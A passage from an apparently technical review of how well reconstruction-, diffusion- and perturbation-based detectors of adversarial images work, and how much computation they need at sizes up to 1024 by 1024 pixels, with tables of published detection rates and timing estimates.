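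That fall overstates the effect of image size, because most of the fixed-budget attacks on MNIST had budgets of 32 to 80 steps, while most of those on Tiny ImageNet had budgets of 8 or 16. The table compares attacks with similar settings and includes SVHN, a set of cropped photographs of house numbers.

| Share flagged | SVHN, 32 × 32 | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Tiny ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
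| PGD, budget 8 | 65.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PGD, budget 16 | 93.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 57.3% | 1.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞) | 8.3% | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Clean images | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

MagNet caught 93% of the stronger PGD attacks on SVHN but under 1% on CIFAR-10, although the images in both datasets are the same size. Image content seems to have mattered far more than the number of pixels. SVHN's house numbers are mostly plain digits on plain backgrounds, while CIFAR-10 has animals and vehicles in varied settings.

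According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, a small perturbation adds too little to the reconstruction error for the image to stand out from clean ones. Their results for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack with a fixed perturbation budget, fit this explanation well. On CIFAR-10, MagNet detected 3% of FGSM images at a budget of 16 and all of them at a budget of 32.

The detector was calibrated to allow 5% false positives on these three datasets, so its threshold was stricter than necessary. A looser threshold would probably not have made it effective against PGD on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, where it flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones.

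Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, also say that MagNet performs worse at high resolution because the extra detail acts as noise. Their own tests only weakly support this, since MagNet did about as well on ten classes of 256 by 256 ImageNet photographs as on CIFAR-10.

### Defense-GAN's search for a latent code

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator G turns a latent code z, a short list of random numbers, into an image, and a discriminator classifies images as generated or real. After training, the generator can produce many images that resemble the training set, but it has no built-in way to find the code for a given photograph.

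Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, find the code by trial and correction. They start from a random z, generate G(z), and measure its squared distance from the submitted image. They then compute how that distance would change with each number in the code and move the code a small step in the direction that reduces it:

z ← z − η∇_z‖G(z) − x‖²,

where η sets the size of the step. After L steps, the search may be stuck at a code that is better than its neighbours but still poor. Defense-GAN therefore runs R searches from different random codes and keeps the best result. The distance that remains is the detection score, and the generated image can go to the classifier as a purified version.

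The restarts matter a great deal. On MNIST with 100 steps, a classifier working from the reconstructions got 70% of clean digits right with one search, 98% with ten and almost 100% with twenty. Each search takes L steps, and each step needs one pass through the generator and one gradient, so

cost = R × L × (one generator pass + its gradient).

With the common setting of ten restarts and 200 steps, the detector runs 2,000 passes and computes 2,000 gradients for every image. The generator for 28 by 28 digits is small. If its layers roughly double the image's width and height from 4 by 4 upwards, one pass takes about 70 million multiplications. Each gradient should take about as many, because the generator's weights stay fixed. The whole search then takes about 280 billion multiplications.

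Samangouei and colleagues measured 0.675 seconds for this search on an NVIDIA Titan X GPU. A single 200-step run took 0.543 seconds, so the other nine restarts added only 24%. Restarts are independent, so they can run in parallel, and one tiny image leaves most of the GPU idle.

A 1024 by 1024 image has 1,337 times as many pixels as a 28 by 28 one. If the generator's computation grew in proportion, one pass would take about 94 billion multiplications and the full search about 374 trillion. A processor that sustained 20 trillion multiplications a second would need about 19 seconds per image. This estimate is for a hypothetical generator and optimistically assumes that 200 steps would still be enough for a portrait.

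Running the restarts in parallel would also help less, because a single large image can already keep the processor busy. It would take a lot of memory too, because the processor has to store the generator's activations to compute the gradient. One layer of 32 channels at full size takes about 134 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so ten parallel searches would need about 1.3 gigabytes for that layer alone.

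Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on faces at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/256 as many pixels as a 1024 by 1024 portrait, and used two restarts instead of ten. Four classifiers identified gender in CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. With Defense-GAN, they were 91% to 93% accurate under the FGSM attack and 75% to 82% accurate under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Without an attack or a defence, they were 95% to 97% accurate.

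### Replacing the search with an encoder

*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) proposes InvGAN, which trains an encoder to estimate an image's latent code directly. This saves computation because the detector no longer needs restarts from random starting codes. It can use the estimate as it is or refine it with T steps of the same gradient search.

Training the encoder requires no photographs, because the correct code for every generated image is known. Lin and colleagues draw a random code, generate an image from it, and train the encoder to recover the code. They also penalise the encoder if the image rebuilt from its predicted code differs too much from the first image, or if a discriminator can tell the rebuilt images from the generator's ordinary output. The encoder is therefore never trained on real photographs, which may contain things that the generator can't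 produce.

Lin and colleagues compare running times by multiplying the number of restarts by the number of steps. They describe InvGAN's time as "significantly shorter" and plot its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, against this count. They don't give a single speed-up factor, and the saving depends heavily on how many steps InvGAN runs. Their main defence tests used 1,000 steps, half of Defense-GAN's usual 2,000. A separate reconstruction test on CIFAR-10 used 200 steps or none.

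The next table shows the estimate above calculated with these settings. The encoder is counted as one more generator pass because its layers mirror the generator's.

| Method | Steps in total | Multiplications at 1024 × 1024 (estimate) | Time at 20 trillion a second (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN, 10 restarts of 200 steps | 2,000 | 374 trillion | 19 seconds |
| InvGAN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 187 trillion | 9 seconds |
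| InvGAN, 200 steps | 200 | 38 trillion | 2 seconds |
| InvGAN, encoder only | 0 | 0.19 trillion | 0.01 seconds |

Skipping the search made little difference in the CIFAR-10 test, where a classifier labelled 59% of the reconstructions correctly both with 200 steps and with none. Searching from a random code, without the encoder, matched the original pixels much more closely but did not preserve the content better. The average squared error was 0.03, against 0.10 for the encoder alone, but the classifier labelled only 44% of those reconstructions correctly.

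Lin and colleagues keep the gradient steps mainly because these steps make the defence harder to attack. If that is the only reason, computation need not rule out GAN reconstruction at 1024 by 1024.

### The trade-off between detail and noise

Accuracy is a harder problem. Wang and colleagues build on the StyleGAN2 face generator, which starts from 512 numbers. A 1024 by 1024 portrait has 6,144 pixel values for each of those numbers. The 512 numbers may be enough to describe the shape of the face, its expression and the colour of the hair, but they can't specify the position of each strand, the texture of the skin and whatever is in the background.

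The generator fills in these details with plausible inventions, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts their differences from the original as errors. A strand of hair drawn a few pixels too far left adds error both where it was drawn and where it should have been. The total error also varies between portraits even without an attack, as the residuals did in the toy model.

More faithful reconstruction reduces this clean error, but it also preserves more of the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues found that, on digits, raising the number of search steps from 25 to 400 improved accuracy on FGSM images from 80% to 93%. At 1,600 steps it had fallen to 91%, although accuracy on clean digits was still rising. They conclude that a long search retains some of the adversarial noise, and warn that the number of steps and restarts may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

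An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a fixed-budget attack changes every pixel value of a portrait by 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the perturbation is unrelated to the clean error. If the model reproduces none of the perturbation, the mean squared error rises by 8² = 64. If it reproduces a share c, the error rises by only 64(1 − c)². Suppose also that clean errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a quarter of the mean, and that the threshold gives 5% false positives.

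| Model | Clean error, mean ± standard deviation | Share of perturbation copied | Rise in error | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact code | 400 ± 100 | 0% | 64 | 16% |
| Moderately detailed | 100 ± 25 | 30% | 31 | 35% |
| Very faithful | 16 ± 4 | 90% | 0.64 | 7% |

The compact model removes the whole perturbation, but this raises its error by 64, which is less than the ordinary variation between portraits. The very faithful model has little error on clean images that could hide the perturbation, but it reproduces almost all of the perturbation, so its error barely rises. The middle model does best but still misses about two attacks in three. If the attack changed each value by 1 step instead of 8, all three models would catch about 5% of attacks, the same as their false positive rate.

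Extra pixels wouldn't help, because they don't reduce the variation between portraits. A real model could avoid the trade-off if it reproduced hair and skin but not adversarial noise. Hair, skin and adversarial noise all consist largely of fine detail, so the model would have to represent the appearance of real hair quite precisely.

MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder reproduces its input closely. Its hidden layers keep the full 32 by 32 size with three channels, so they have room for every value in the image. Meng and Chen trained it to remove added random noise, which discourages copying, but adversarial noise is not random. Shen and colleagues report that the compression network in their own detector can fail in two ways. Its reconstruction of a clean image may lose information the classifier needs, and its reconstruction of an attacked image may still be adversarial.

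InvGAN's detection score is the distance between the classifier's internal features for the image and for its reconstruction, rather than between their pixels, so an error in the hair affects the score only if those features depend on hair. For CelebA faces, Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 against FGSM with a budget of 8 and 0.78 against Carlini-Wagner. Defense-GAN reached 0.88 and 0.73. If clean and attacked scores both follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to catching about 58% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and 0.78 to about 28%.

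Comparing features or predictions still requires a reconstruction that the classifier can recognise. Rebuilding clean CIFAR-10 images before classifying them reduced accuracy from 95% to 66% with InvGAN and to 44% with Defense-GAN. On CelebA, accuracy fell from 97% to 93% with InvGAN and to 89% with Defense-GAN. Faces are more alike than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so a GAN can represent them better. But the CelebA reconstructions only had to preserve a broad attribute, while a face recogniser depends on smaller differences between individuals.

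### CNet and reconstruction from the predicted label

Yang and colleagues introduced the detector CNet in 2022. As Shen and colleagues describe it, CNet uses a generator to rebuild the image to fit the label that the protected model predicted, then measures the difference between this reconstruction and the input.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the model labels it a dog. CNet rebuilds the picture as a dog, which does not match the cat in the input. For an unaltered photograph, the label is usually right, so the reconstruction should show a cat. In principle, the mismatch depends on how different cats and dogs look and hardly at all on the size of the perturbation. A minimum-norm attacker would therefore gain little from making smaller changes.

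CNet also avoids a long search. Shen and colleagues measured about 0.22 seconds per image with one query to the protected model, compared with 0.18 seconds and two queries for MagNet. The largest image size they give is 256 by 256, so these times are weak evidence of how long either method would take at 1024 by 1024.

A weakness of this approach is that the generator has to learn what every class looks like. Shen and colleagues found that CNet did much worse on ImageNet with 1,000 classes than with ten, and they argue that a model with more labels is harder for a second network to match. Detection is also harder when classes are similar. If an attack changes the predicted label from one breed of terrier to another, a correct reconstruction of the wrong breed may still closely resemble the input.

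The comparison also changed the number of training images per class, from 5,000 in the ten-class set to 200 in the 1,000-class set. Some of CNet's decline may therefore come from having fewer examples of each class, which would be easier to fix.

Both difficulties get worse with faces, where each identity is a class. Photographs of two sisters may look more alike than two photographs of one sister in different light. Shen and colleagues' face test used 100 people with 400 training images each, but few real collections have that many images per person. Most people in LFW appear in a single photograph, which is hardly enough for a generator to learn what someone looks like from other angles.

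According to Shen and colleagues, CNet fails completely on labels missing from its training data. A face recogniser can enrol a new person without retraining by storing one embedding, but a generator that works from a fixed list of names would have no entry for that person. The generator could instead use the embedding to draw the face that the recogniser identified. To detect an impersonation, the drawing would have to be accurate enough to distinguish the attacker from the victim.

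## Detectors that rebuild the image with diffusion models

A GAN that rebuilds a portrait from a few hundred numbers has to make up most of the fine detail, whereas a diffusion model can start from a noisy copy of the portrait and keep whatever the noise does not hide. However, most diffusion methods need a lot of computation because they run a large network tens or hundreds of times per image. Two such methods are detectors, and both were accurate on photographs of 224 to 512 pixels a side. For a 1024 by 1024 image, one would need about a minute and the other probably more than twenty. The fastest diffusion methods take well under a second, but they only remove adversarial perturbations and do not detect them.

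### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove random noise. To train it, developers mix a clean image x with normally distributed noise n:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n.

As the noise level t rises, usually from 0 to 1,000, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the image fades into pure noise. The network receives the noisy image and t, and learns to predict the noise n. To generate a new image, developers start from pure noise and have the network remove a little at a time until t reaches 0.

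Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use this process in a defence called DiffPure. It adds noise to the submitted image up to a chosen level t*, runs the model back from t* to 0, and gives the result to the classifier. DiffPure produces a cleaned image but no score, so it does not detect adversarial examples.

Under a common noise schedule, t* = 150 is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 66 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. That hides a perturbation of 4 levels but leaves the outline of a dog or a face visible. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as the noise increases. But too much noise also hides the content that determines the label, which limits how high t* can be.

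Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, measured this trade-off with a faster method of the same kind. When they raised t* from 20 to 250, accuracy on PGD images rose from 43% to 68%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 81% to 77%.

The best t* may also depend on image size. Each 4 by 4 block of a 1024 by 1024 image covers the same area as one pixel of a 256 by 256 version. The noise in each pixel is independent, so averaging a block's 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. A fine-grained perturbation would still disappear, but one that shifts whole blocks in the same direction would survive better. Hiding that shift as well as t* = 150 does at 256 pixels would take noise four times as strong, which the same schedule reaches at a t* of about 400. Nobody has tested this calculation on portraits.

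A higher t* also takes longer, because each denoising step needs the result of the one before. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure's running time grows in proportion to t* and is too long for real-time use. Lei and colleagues timed DiffPure at three image sizes on an NVIDIA F40 processor.

| DiffPure, time per image | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 | 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t* = 100 | 10 s | 27 s | 145 s |
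| t* = 250 | 24 s | 70 s | 360 s |
| t* = 500 | 45 s | 140 s | 720 s |

DiffPure's running times rose by a factor of 14.5 to 16 when images grew from 256 to 1024 pixels a side, close to the 16-fold increase in pixels. At t* = 400, a 1024 by 1024 image would take nearly ten minutes. These tests measured only speed, not how well DiffPure purifies an image of that size.

### Inverting an image to noise and back

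*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (Lorenz, Durall and Keuper, 2024) uses a diffusion model for detection. The model first inverts the submitted image, adding the noise that the network predicts at each step until almost only noise remains. It then removes the noise step by step to rebuild the image. Because this version adds no fresh randomness, it can follow nearly the same path in both directions.

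The reconstruction doesn't have to be perfect. The hypothesis is that adversarial images lie outside the range of images the diffusion model has learned, so reconstruction leaves different traces in them than in clean images. A standard image classifier, such as ResNet-50, then learns to separate reconstructions of clean images from reconstructions of attacked ones. Training it requires example attacks, so the method also belongs to the family of trained classifiers.

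For each attack, Lorenz and colleagues collected 10,000 clean and 10,000 successfully attacked images and kept a tenth for testing. They compared two sizes of ImageNet photographs under PGD with a budget of 1 step. The AUROC rose from 0.9909 at 224 by 224 to 0.9981 at 512 by 512, while the share of attacks missed fell from 5.0% to 1.5% and the false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 2.6%.

With about 1,000 clean test images at each size, false alarms fell from 87 to 26. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, and it agrees with the toy model's prediction for fixed-budget attacks. But the two tests used different diffusion models, and Lorenz and colleagues cropped the smaller images from 256 by 256 reconstructions. Many ImageNet photographs are also less than 512 pixels wide or high. Enlarging them adds no fine detail, so a perturbation added afterwards would stand out more than in a sharp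 photograph of the same size.

A comparison with one attack at one budget can show that the detector still works at 512 pixels, but not that accuracy generally rises with size. It also provides no evidence about minimum-norm attacks at that size, because Lorenz and colleagues tested them only on smaller images.

| Attack on ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1 | 5.0% | 8.7% |
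| PGD, budget 8 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AutoAttack, budget 1 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| AutoAttack, budget 8 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9.9% | 12.4% |

Carlini-Wagner was the hardest of these attacks to detect, but the diffusion-based detector still did far better against it than the Fourier-spectrum detector, which did no better than chance on 128 by 128 faces. The published DeepFool results, 6.4% missed and 7.0% false alarms, are identical in every column to those for Square, an unrelated attack, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

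The diffusion model may not be worth the extra computation for detecting fixed-budget attacks. Lorenz and colleagues list 95.8% accuracy for their detector against AutoAttack with a budget of 4 on ImageNet. The Fourier-spectrum detector that also uses the classifier's feature maps needs no generative model, and they list it at 97.1%.

Lorenz and colleagues also trained one version of the detector on five attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and found that its ability to detect attacks missing from its training data was "very low". They recommend using the method to complement other defences.

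Running fewer steps saves time but sharply reduces accuracy. With the usual 1,000 steps, accuracy against PGD with a budget of 1 was 93%. It fell to 89% with 750 steps, 80% with 500 and 53% with 250. At 250 steps, the detector also flagged 92% of clean images. Doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 raised accuracy to 96% and cut the false alarm rate from 8.7% to 4.1%.

If inversion takes as many steps as reconstruction, each image needs 2,000 passes through the network. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, measured 4.13 seconds for 100 DiffPure steps on a 256 by 256 image, using an H100, a fast data-centre processor. At that rate, 2,000 passes would take about 83 seconds at 256 by 256 and, if time grows with the number of pixels, about 22 minutes at 1024 by 1024. Lei and colleagues' timings on their slower processor imply about 48 minutes. Both estimates assume that a suitable model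 exists for images of that size.

### Averaging the score over many noise levels

EPS-AD is a detector that uses a diffusion model without completing a reconstruction. It relies on the score, which in this context means the gradient of the log-probability of an image,

∇ log p_t(x_t),

where p_t is the distribution of clean images after noise of level t. The score has one entry for each pixel value and points towards more probable images. A diffusion model supplies it almost for free, as the predicted noise divided by −√(1 − ᾱ_t). An unusual image should have a larger score because it lies further from the probable ones.

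Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, compared the size of the score for 200 clean and attacked ImageNet photographs. At any one noise level, most clean images had smaller scores than the attacked ones. But the sizes also changed with the noise level, and the ranges for the two groups overlapped heavily. They therefore average the score over many levels:

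S(x) = average of ∇ log p_t(x_t) over t from 0 to T.

They call S(x) the expected perturbation score, or EPS. It is a vector as long as the image, and its direction carries information that its size alone would lose. EPS-AD therefore compares the whole vector with those of n clean reference images, x₁ to x_n. It measures the similarity of two vectors with a function such as

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²)),

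which is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The detection score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of samples:

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(x)) + k(S(x), S(x)).

With this choice of k, the first and last terms are the same for every submitted image, so only the middle term makes detection scores differ. An image scores high when its EPS is unlike those of the reference images. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use a version of k that includes a trained network.

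*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes a purifier that uses score size to choose how much noise to add to each image, and its results give some further evidence for averaging. With a single noise level instead of EPS, the purifier still improved accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but accuracy under attack fell from 48.0% to 47.2% with one purifier and from 36.7% to 34.2% with another. The first drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence by itself.

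Zhang and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which all pixel values are independent and normally distributed. There, a perturbation shifts the EPS by a vector μ, while clean vectors vary with a variance of σ_S² in each of their d entries. The squared distance between two clean vectors then has a standard deviation of 2σ_S²√(2d), and the perturbation raises its mean by ‖μ‖². The signal-to-noise ratio is

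‖μ‖² / (2σ_S²√(2d)).

Since μ is proportional to the perturbation, this ratio changes with image size as it does in the toy model of pixel residuals, and the same caveat about correlated pixels applies. On this analysis, averaging makes the detector more stable but doesn't stop minimum-norm attacks from becoming harder to detect in larger images.

### The accuracy and cost of EPS-AD

*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) compares EPS-AD with other detectors on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with images resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector. Against nine fixed-budget attacks with a budget of 4, EPS-AD's AUROC was between 0.9908 and 0.9998. Against the same attacks on 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 images, it was at least 0.9998. AUROC was therefore nearly as high on images with 64 times as many pixels, but the datasets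 differ in much more than image size, and the tests included no minimum-norm attacks.

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* reports that EPS-AD took 396.81 seconds to check 100 images from ImageNet100 on two NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics processors, or about 4 seconds per image. A trained classifier took 4.85 seconds for all 100, and LID, the nearest-neighbour detector, took 1.80. EPS-AD took 82 times as long as the trained classifier and did only slightly better, since the classifier's AUROC was at least 0.986 against every attack.

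If running time is proportional to the number of pixels, EPS-AD would need about 63 seconds for a 1024 by 1024 image. This is an estimate, but the assumption seems reasonable given DiffPure's measured growth of 14 to 16 times. At that speed, checking 100,000 portraits a day would take about 73 machines running around the clock. A faster detector could screen the portraits first and pass on only the suspicious ones, but EPS-AD would never check the attacks the first detector missed.

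More hardware could shorten the time EPS-AD takes per image, although the total amount of computation would stay the same. EPS-AD processes each noise level independently, so several processors can work on different levels at the same time. This is impossible for DiffPure, whose steps must run in order.

Memory use also grows with image size. The system can compute the reference vectors once and store them, but each has as many values as an image. At 32-bit precision, 1,000 reference vectors would take 0.8 gigabytes at 256 by 256 and 12.6 gigabytes at 1024 by 1024.

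### Faster purification

Recent work has focused on making purification faster. Nguyen and colleagues introduce NADD, which uses a type of diffusion model that needs fewer steps. NADD adds more noise than DiffPure, both before and during denoising, and repeatedly corrects the image, because a result too close to the submitted image might keep the perturbation and one too far from it might show something else.

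NADD took 29 steps and 1.08 seconds to process a 256 by 256 ImageNet image on an H100. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds, and an earlier method that repeats the purification eight times took 46.98 seconds. With NADD, a classifier was 44% accurate under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, NADD would take about 17 seconds for a 1024 by 1024 image.

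In *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, Park, Park and colleagues present PuriFlow, which processes the image before diffusion. A super-resolution network doubles the image's width and height, filling in plausible detail, and the result is then shrunk back. This step restores some of the features that the attack distorted and takes about 0.01 seconds. With t* = 10, the whole process took 1.09 seconds per ImageNet image on an RTX 4090. Accuracy under a PGD attack that targeted only the classifier was 50%, compared with 38% for diffusion alone and 31% for super-resolution alone.

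The time is short because t* is low. Against AutoAttack, where the attacker took the purification into account, Park and colleagues used t* = 130. If each step took as long as before, that would take about 14 seconds per picture.

Lei and colleagues reduce the process to a single pass through the network with a method called OSCP. They use consistency distillation, which trains a network to jump from any noise level directly to the clean image instead of taking many small steps. They also train it on attacked examples so that it removes adversarial noise along with random noise. An edge map of the submitted image guides the reconstruction and helps preserve shapes.

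OSCP took 0.05 seconds at 256 by 256, 0.1 seconds at 512 by 512 and 0.5 seconds at 1024 by 1024, whatever the value of t*. At the largest size it was 720 times as fast as DiffPure with t* = 250. As with DiffPure, the timings at 1024 by 1024 don't measure how well OSCP purifies images of that size. Lei and colleagues trained the network on 512 by 512 images and present the times as those it would need if trained at each size.

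Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, use a similar one-step method with a different training objective and outlines at several scales. They report about 0.2 seconds per ImageNet image. In the same comparison, OSCP took 0.8 seconds, eight times as long as Lei and colleagues reported for ImageNet, so small differences between papers' timings are weak evidence that one method is faster.

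| Method | Output | Time per smaller image | Time at 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion and classification | Detection score | 83 s at 256 × 256 (estimate) | 22 minutes (estimate) |
| EPS-AD | Detection score | 4.0 s at 256 × 256 | 63 s (estimate) |
| DiffPure, t* = 100 | Purified image | 4.1 s at 256 × 256 | 145 s (measured, slower processor) |
| NADD | Purified image | 1.1 s at 256 × 256 | 17 s (estimate) |
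| PuriFlow, t* = 10 | Purified image | 1.1 s on ImageNet | – |
| DBLP | Purified image | 0.2 s on ImageNet | – |
| OSCP | Purified image | 0.05 s at 256 × 256 | 0.5 s (measured) |

### Working in a compressed space

OSCP and DBLP both build on Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. Its diffusion network works on an autoencoder's latent code instead of on pixels. The encoder reduces the width and height eightfold and stores four numbers at each position. A 1024 by 1024 colour image therefore goes from

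1024 × 1024 × 3 = 3,145,728 values to 128 × 128 × 4 = 65,536 values,

which is 48 times fewer. The number of positions falls 64-fold, and with it the work of each convolutional layer of a given width.

Lei and colleagues credit the latent space for OSCP's efficiency on large images, but their timings suggest that using a single diffusion step matters more. At 1024 by 1024, DiffPure with t* = 250 takes about 1.4 seconds per step, while OSCP takes 0.5 seconds in total. Cutting 250 steps to one therefore accounts for a factor of 250, and everything else for a factor of about 3. The second factor is small partly because the encoder and decoder still process the full-size image. OSCP's running time also grows fivefold from 512 to 1024 pixels a side, so compression reduces the running time but doesn't slow its growth with image size.

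### What the decoder loses on faces

The encoder replaces each 8 by 8 block of pixels, which holds 192 values, with four numbers. Neighbouring blocks add some information, but the decoder still generates some detail that the encoding doesn't contain, as a GAN does. Smooth skin is easy to encode this way, but eyelashes, pores, iris patterns and the edges of small moles are much harder.

Losing detail within each block of 8 by 8 pixels matters less for a large portrait than for a small one. A face recogniser that takes 112 by 112 crops shrinks a 1024 by 1024 face about ninefold in each direction, so it would lose most of that detail anyway. An eye 120 pixels wide in the full-size portrait spans 15 blocks, enough to describe the shape of the eyelids. If the system first shrinks the portrait to 256 by 256, the same eye spans fewer than four blocks, and the decoder may alter features that help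 to identify the person. Latent purification could therefore be safer for faces at full resolution, though it would take about half a second per image.

Two face tests leave this question open. Lei and colleagues attacked 1,000 CelebA-HQ portraits so that face recognisers would mistake each one for a chosen person. After OSCP, 87% of the portraits no longer matched that person according to the widely used recogniser ArcFace, and 98% no longer did according to FaceNet. For DBLP, Huang and colleagues report 82% with ArcFace and 99% with FaceNet.

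Both tests count only whether the purified portrait stops matching the attacker's target. They don't measure how often it still matches the person it shows, so a purifier that replaced every face with a grey square would score 100%. Even a strong blur scored 51% with FaceNet. Lei and colleagues don't give the image size for this test, although they list CelebA-HQ as 1024 by 1024 in their timing comparison.

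### Using a fast purifier as a detector

A system could detect attacks by comparing the image before and after purification, as MagNet does with an autoencoder. Comparing pixels would work badly because the purifier's own errors would hide the perturbation, as in the GAN example with a compact code. On ImageNet, Lei and colleagues' measurements imply that an attack with a budget of 8 changed a typical pixel value by about 5 steps, while OSCP's output differed from the clean original by about 16, and DiffPure's by about as much.

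Comparing the classifier's predictions before and after purification is more promising. In Lei and colleagues' main test, AutoAttack with a budget of 4 reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy to zero, and purification with OSCP restored it to 74%. Purification therefore changed the labels of at least 74% of the attacked images, and a detector that flags any image whose label changes would have caught them.

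On clean images, OSCP reduced accuracy from 80.6% to 77.6%, so the false positive rate would have been at least 3%. It could be considerably higher, because the change in accuracy doesn't count images that moved from one wrong label to another, and images that became correct cancel out some that became wrong.

The detection rate also depends on the attacker ignoring the purifier. DiffPure kept the same type of classifier 73% accurate in Lei and colleagues' AutoAttack test, but Park and colleagues list only 41% accuracy against an attack that had the same budget and took the purification into account.

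For faces, the detector could check whether a portrait still matches the claimed identity after purification. The two face tests suggest that many impersonations would fail this check. Neither test measured the false positive rate, which would be the share of genuine users who also fail it.

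## Detectors that alter the input and compare predictions

Many perturbation-based detectors check whether a prediction survives a simple change to the image, such as blurring, rounding or random noise, which doesn't require a generative model. Their running time is roughly the number of calls to the protected model times the time per call, plus the time needed to alter the image. The number of calls ranges from one to about a thousand. In tests on images of up to 256 by 256 pixels, accuracy did not generally decline with image size, but it fell when the number of classes rose from 10 to 1,000.

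### Why a small change can undo an attack

A decision boundary is where a model switches from one label to another. An attack has to push an image across a boundary with only a small change, so the result often lies close to that boundary, where another small change can push it back. Shen and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack by moving from each image in 1,000 random directions until the label changed. The attacked image was closer to a boundary than its clean original in 96% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 95% on ImageNet.

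A rough calculation shows how image size could matter. Call the amount by which the true class's score exceeds the best wrong score the margin, and suppose that it changes linearly near the image. The clean margin is m and its gradient is g. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ per pixel value shifts the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ‖g‖₂. A fixed-budget attack lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₁, which leaves the image

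(ε‖g‖₁ − m) / (σ‖g‖₂)

noise standard deviations beyond the boundary. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem, ‖g‖₁ grows as √d in an untrained network while ‖g‖₂ stays the same.

Suppose the clean margin is 3 of these standard deviations and the attack lowers it by 4 on a 32 by 32 image. This puts the image 1 standard deviation beyond the boundary, so noise restores the true label in about 16% of copies. On a 64 by 64 image, the same ε lowers the margin by 8. The image is then 5 standard deviations beyond the boundary, and noise almost never restores the label. A minimum-norm attack stops just beyond the boundary, so noise restores the label in about half of the copies at any image size.

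A blur can do better than noise because it removes part of the perturbation. In this example, it would have to remove more than a quarter of the perturbation's effect at 32 by 32 and about 98% at 1024 by 1024. Fixed-budget attacks should therefore become harder for these detectors to catch as images grow, unless the attacker lowers ε. The prediction is the opposite for detectors that look for traces in the pixels. But real decision boundaries aren't flat, and the experiments below don't isolate this effect.

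### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplify the image in several ways and compare the model's predictions before and after. The first way reduces the number of colour levels. With pixel values x between 0 and 1, squeezing to i bits means computing

round(x(2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1).

Rounding pixel values to five bits leaves 32 levels, about 8 steps apart on the 0-to-255 scale, so many small changes disappear. Rounding doesn't help against attacks that change a few pixels a lot, but a median filter does, because it replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, usually 2 by 2. The third method, non-local means, averages each patch with similar patches nearby.

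Let p(x) be the model's class probabilities for the original image and p(x_s) those for a squeezed copy. The detector takes the largest value of

‖p(x) − p(x_s)‖₁

over the three copies. This score runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for complete certainty in two different classes. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images would exceed it. With the original and three copies, the detector makes four calls to the model.

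| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32: caught | ImageNet, 224 × 224: caught |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Repeated FGSM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 100% | 91.5% |
| All attacks tested | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The overall detection rate was almost the same at both sizes. Fixed-budget attacks were harder to catch than minimum-norm attacks, as the calculation predicts, but they became easier to catch on the larger images. The smaller budgets on ImageNet may explain this, since FGSM changed pixel values by up to about 4 steps on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, and repeated FGSM by up to about 2 and 1. Each detection rate for a single attack is also based on only about 50 images.

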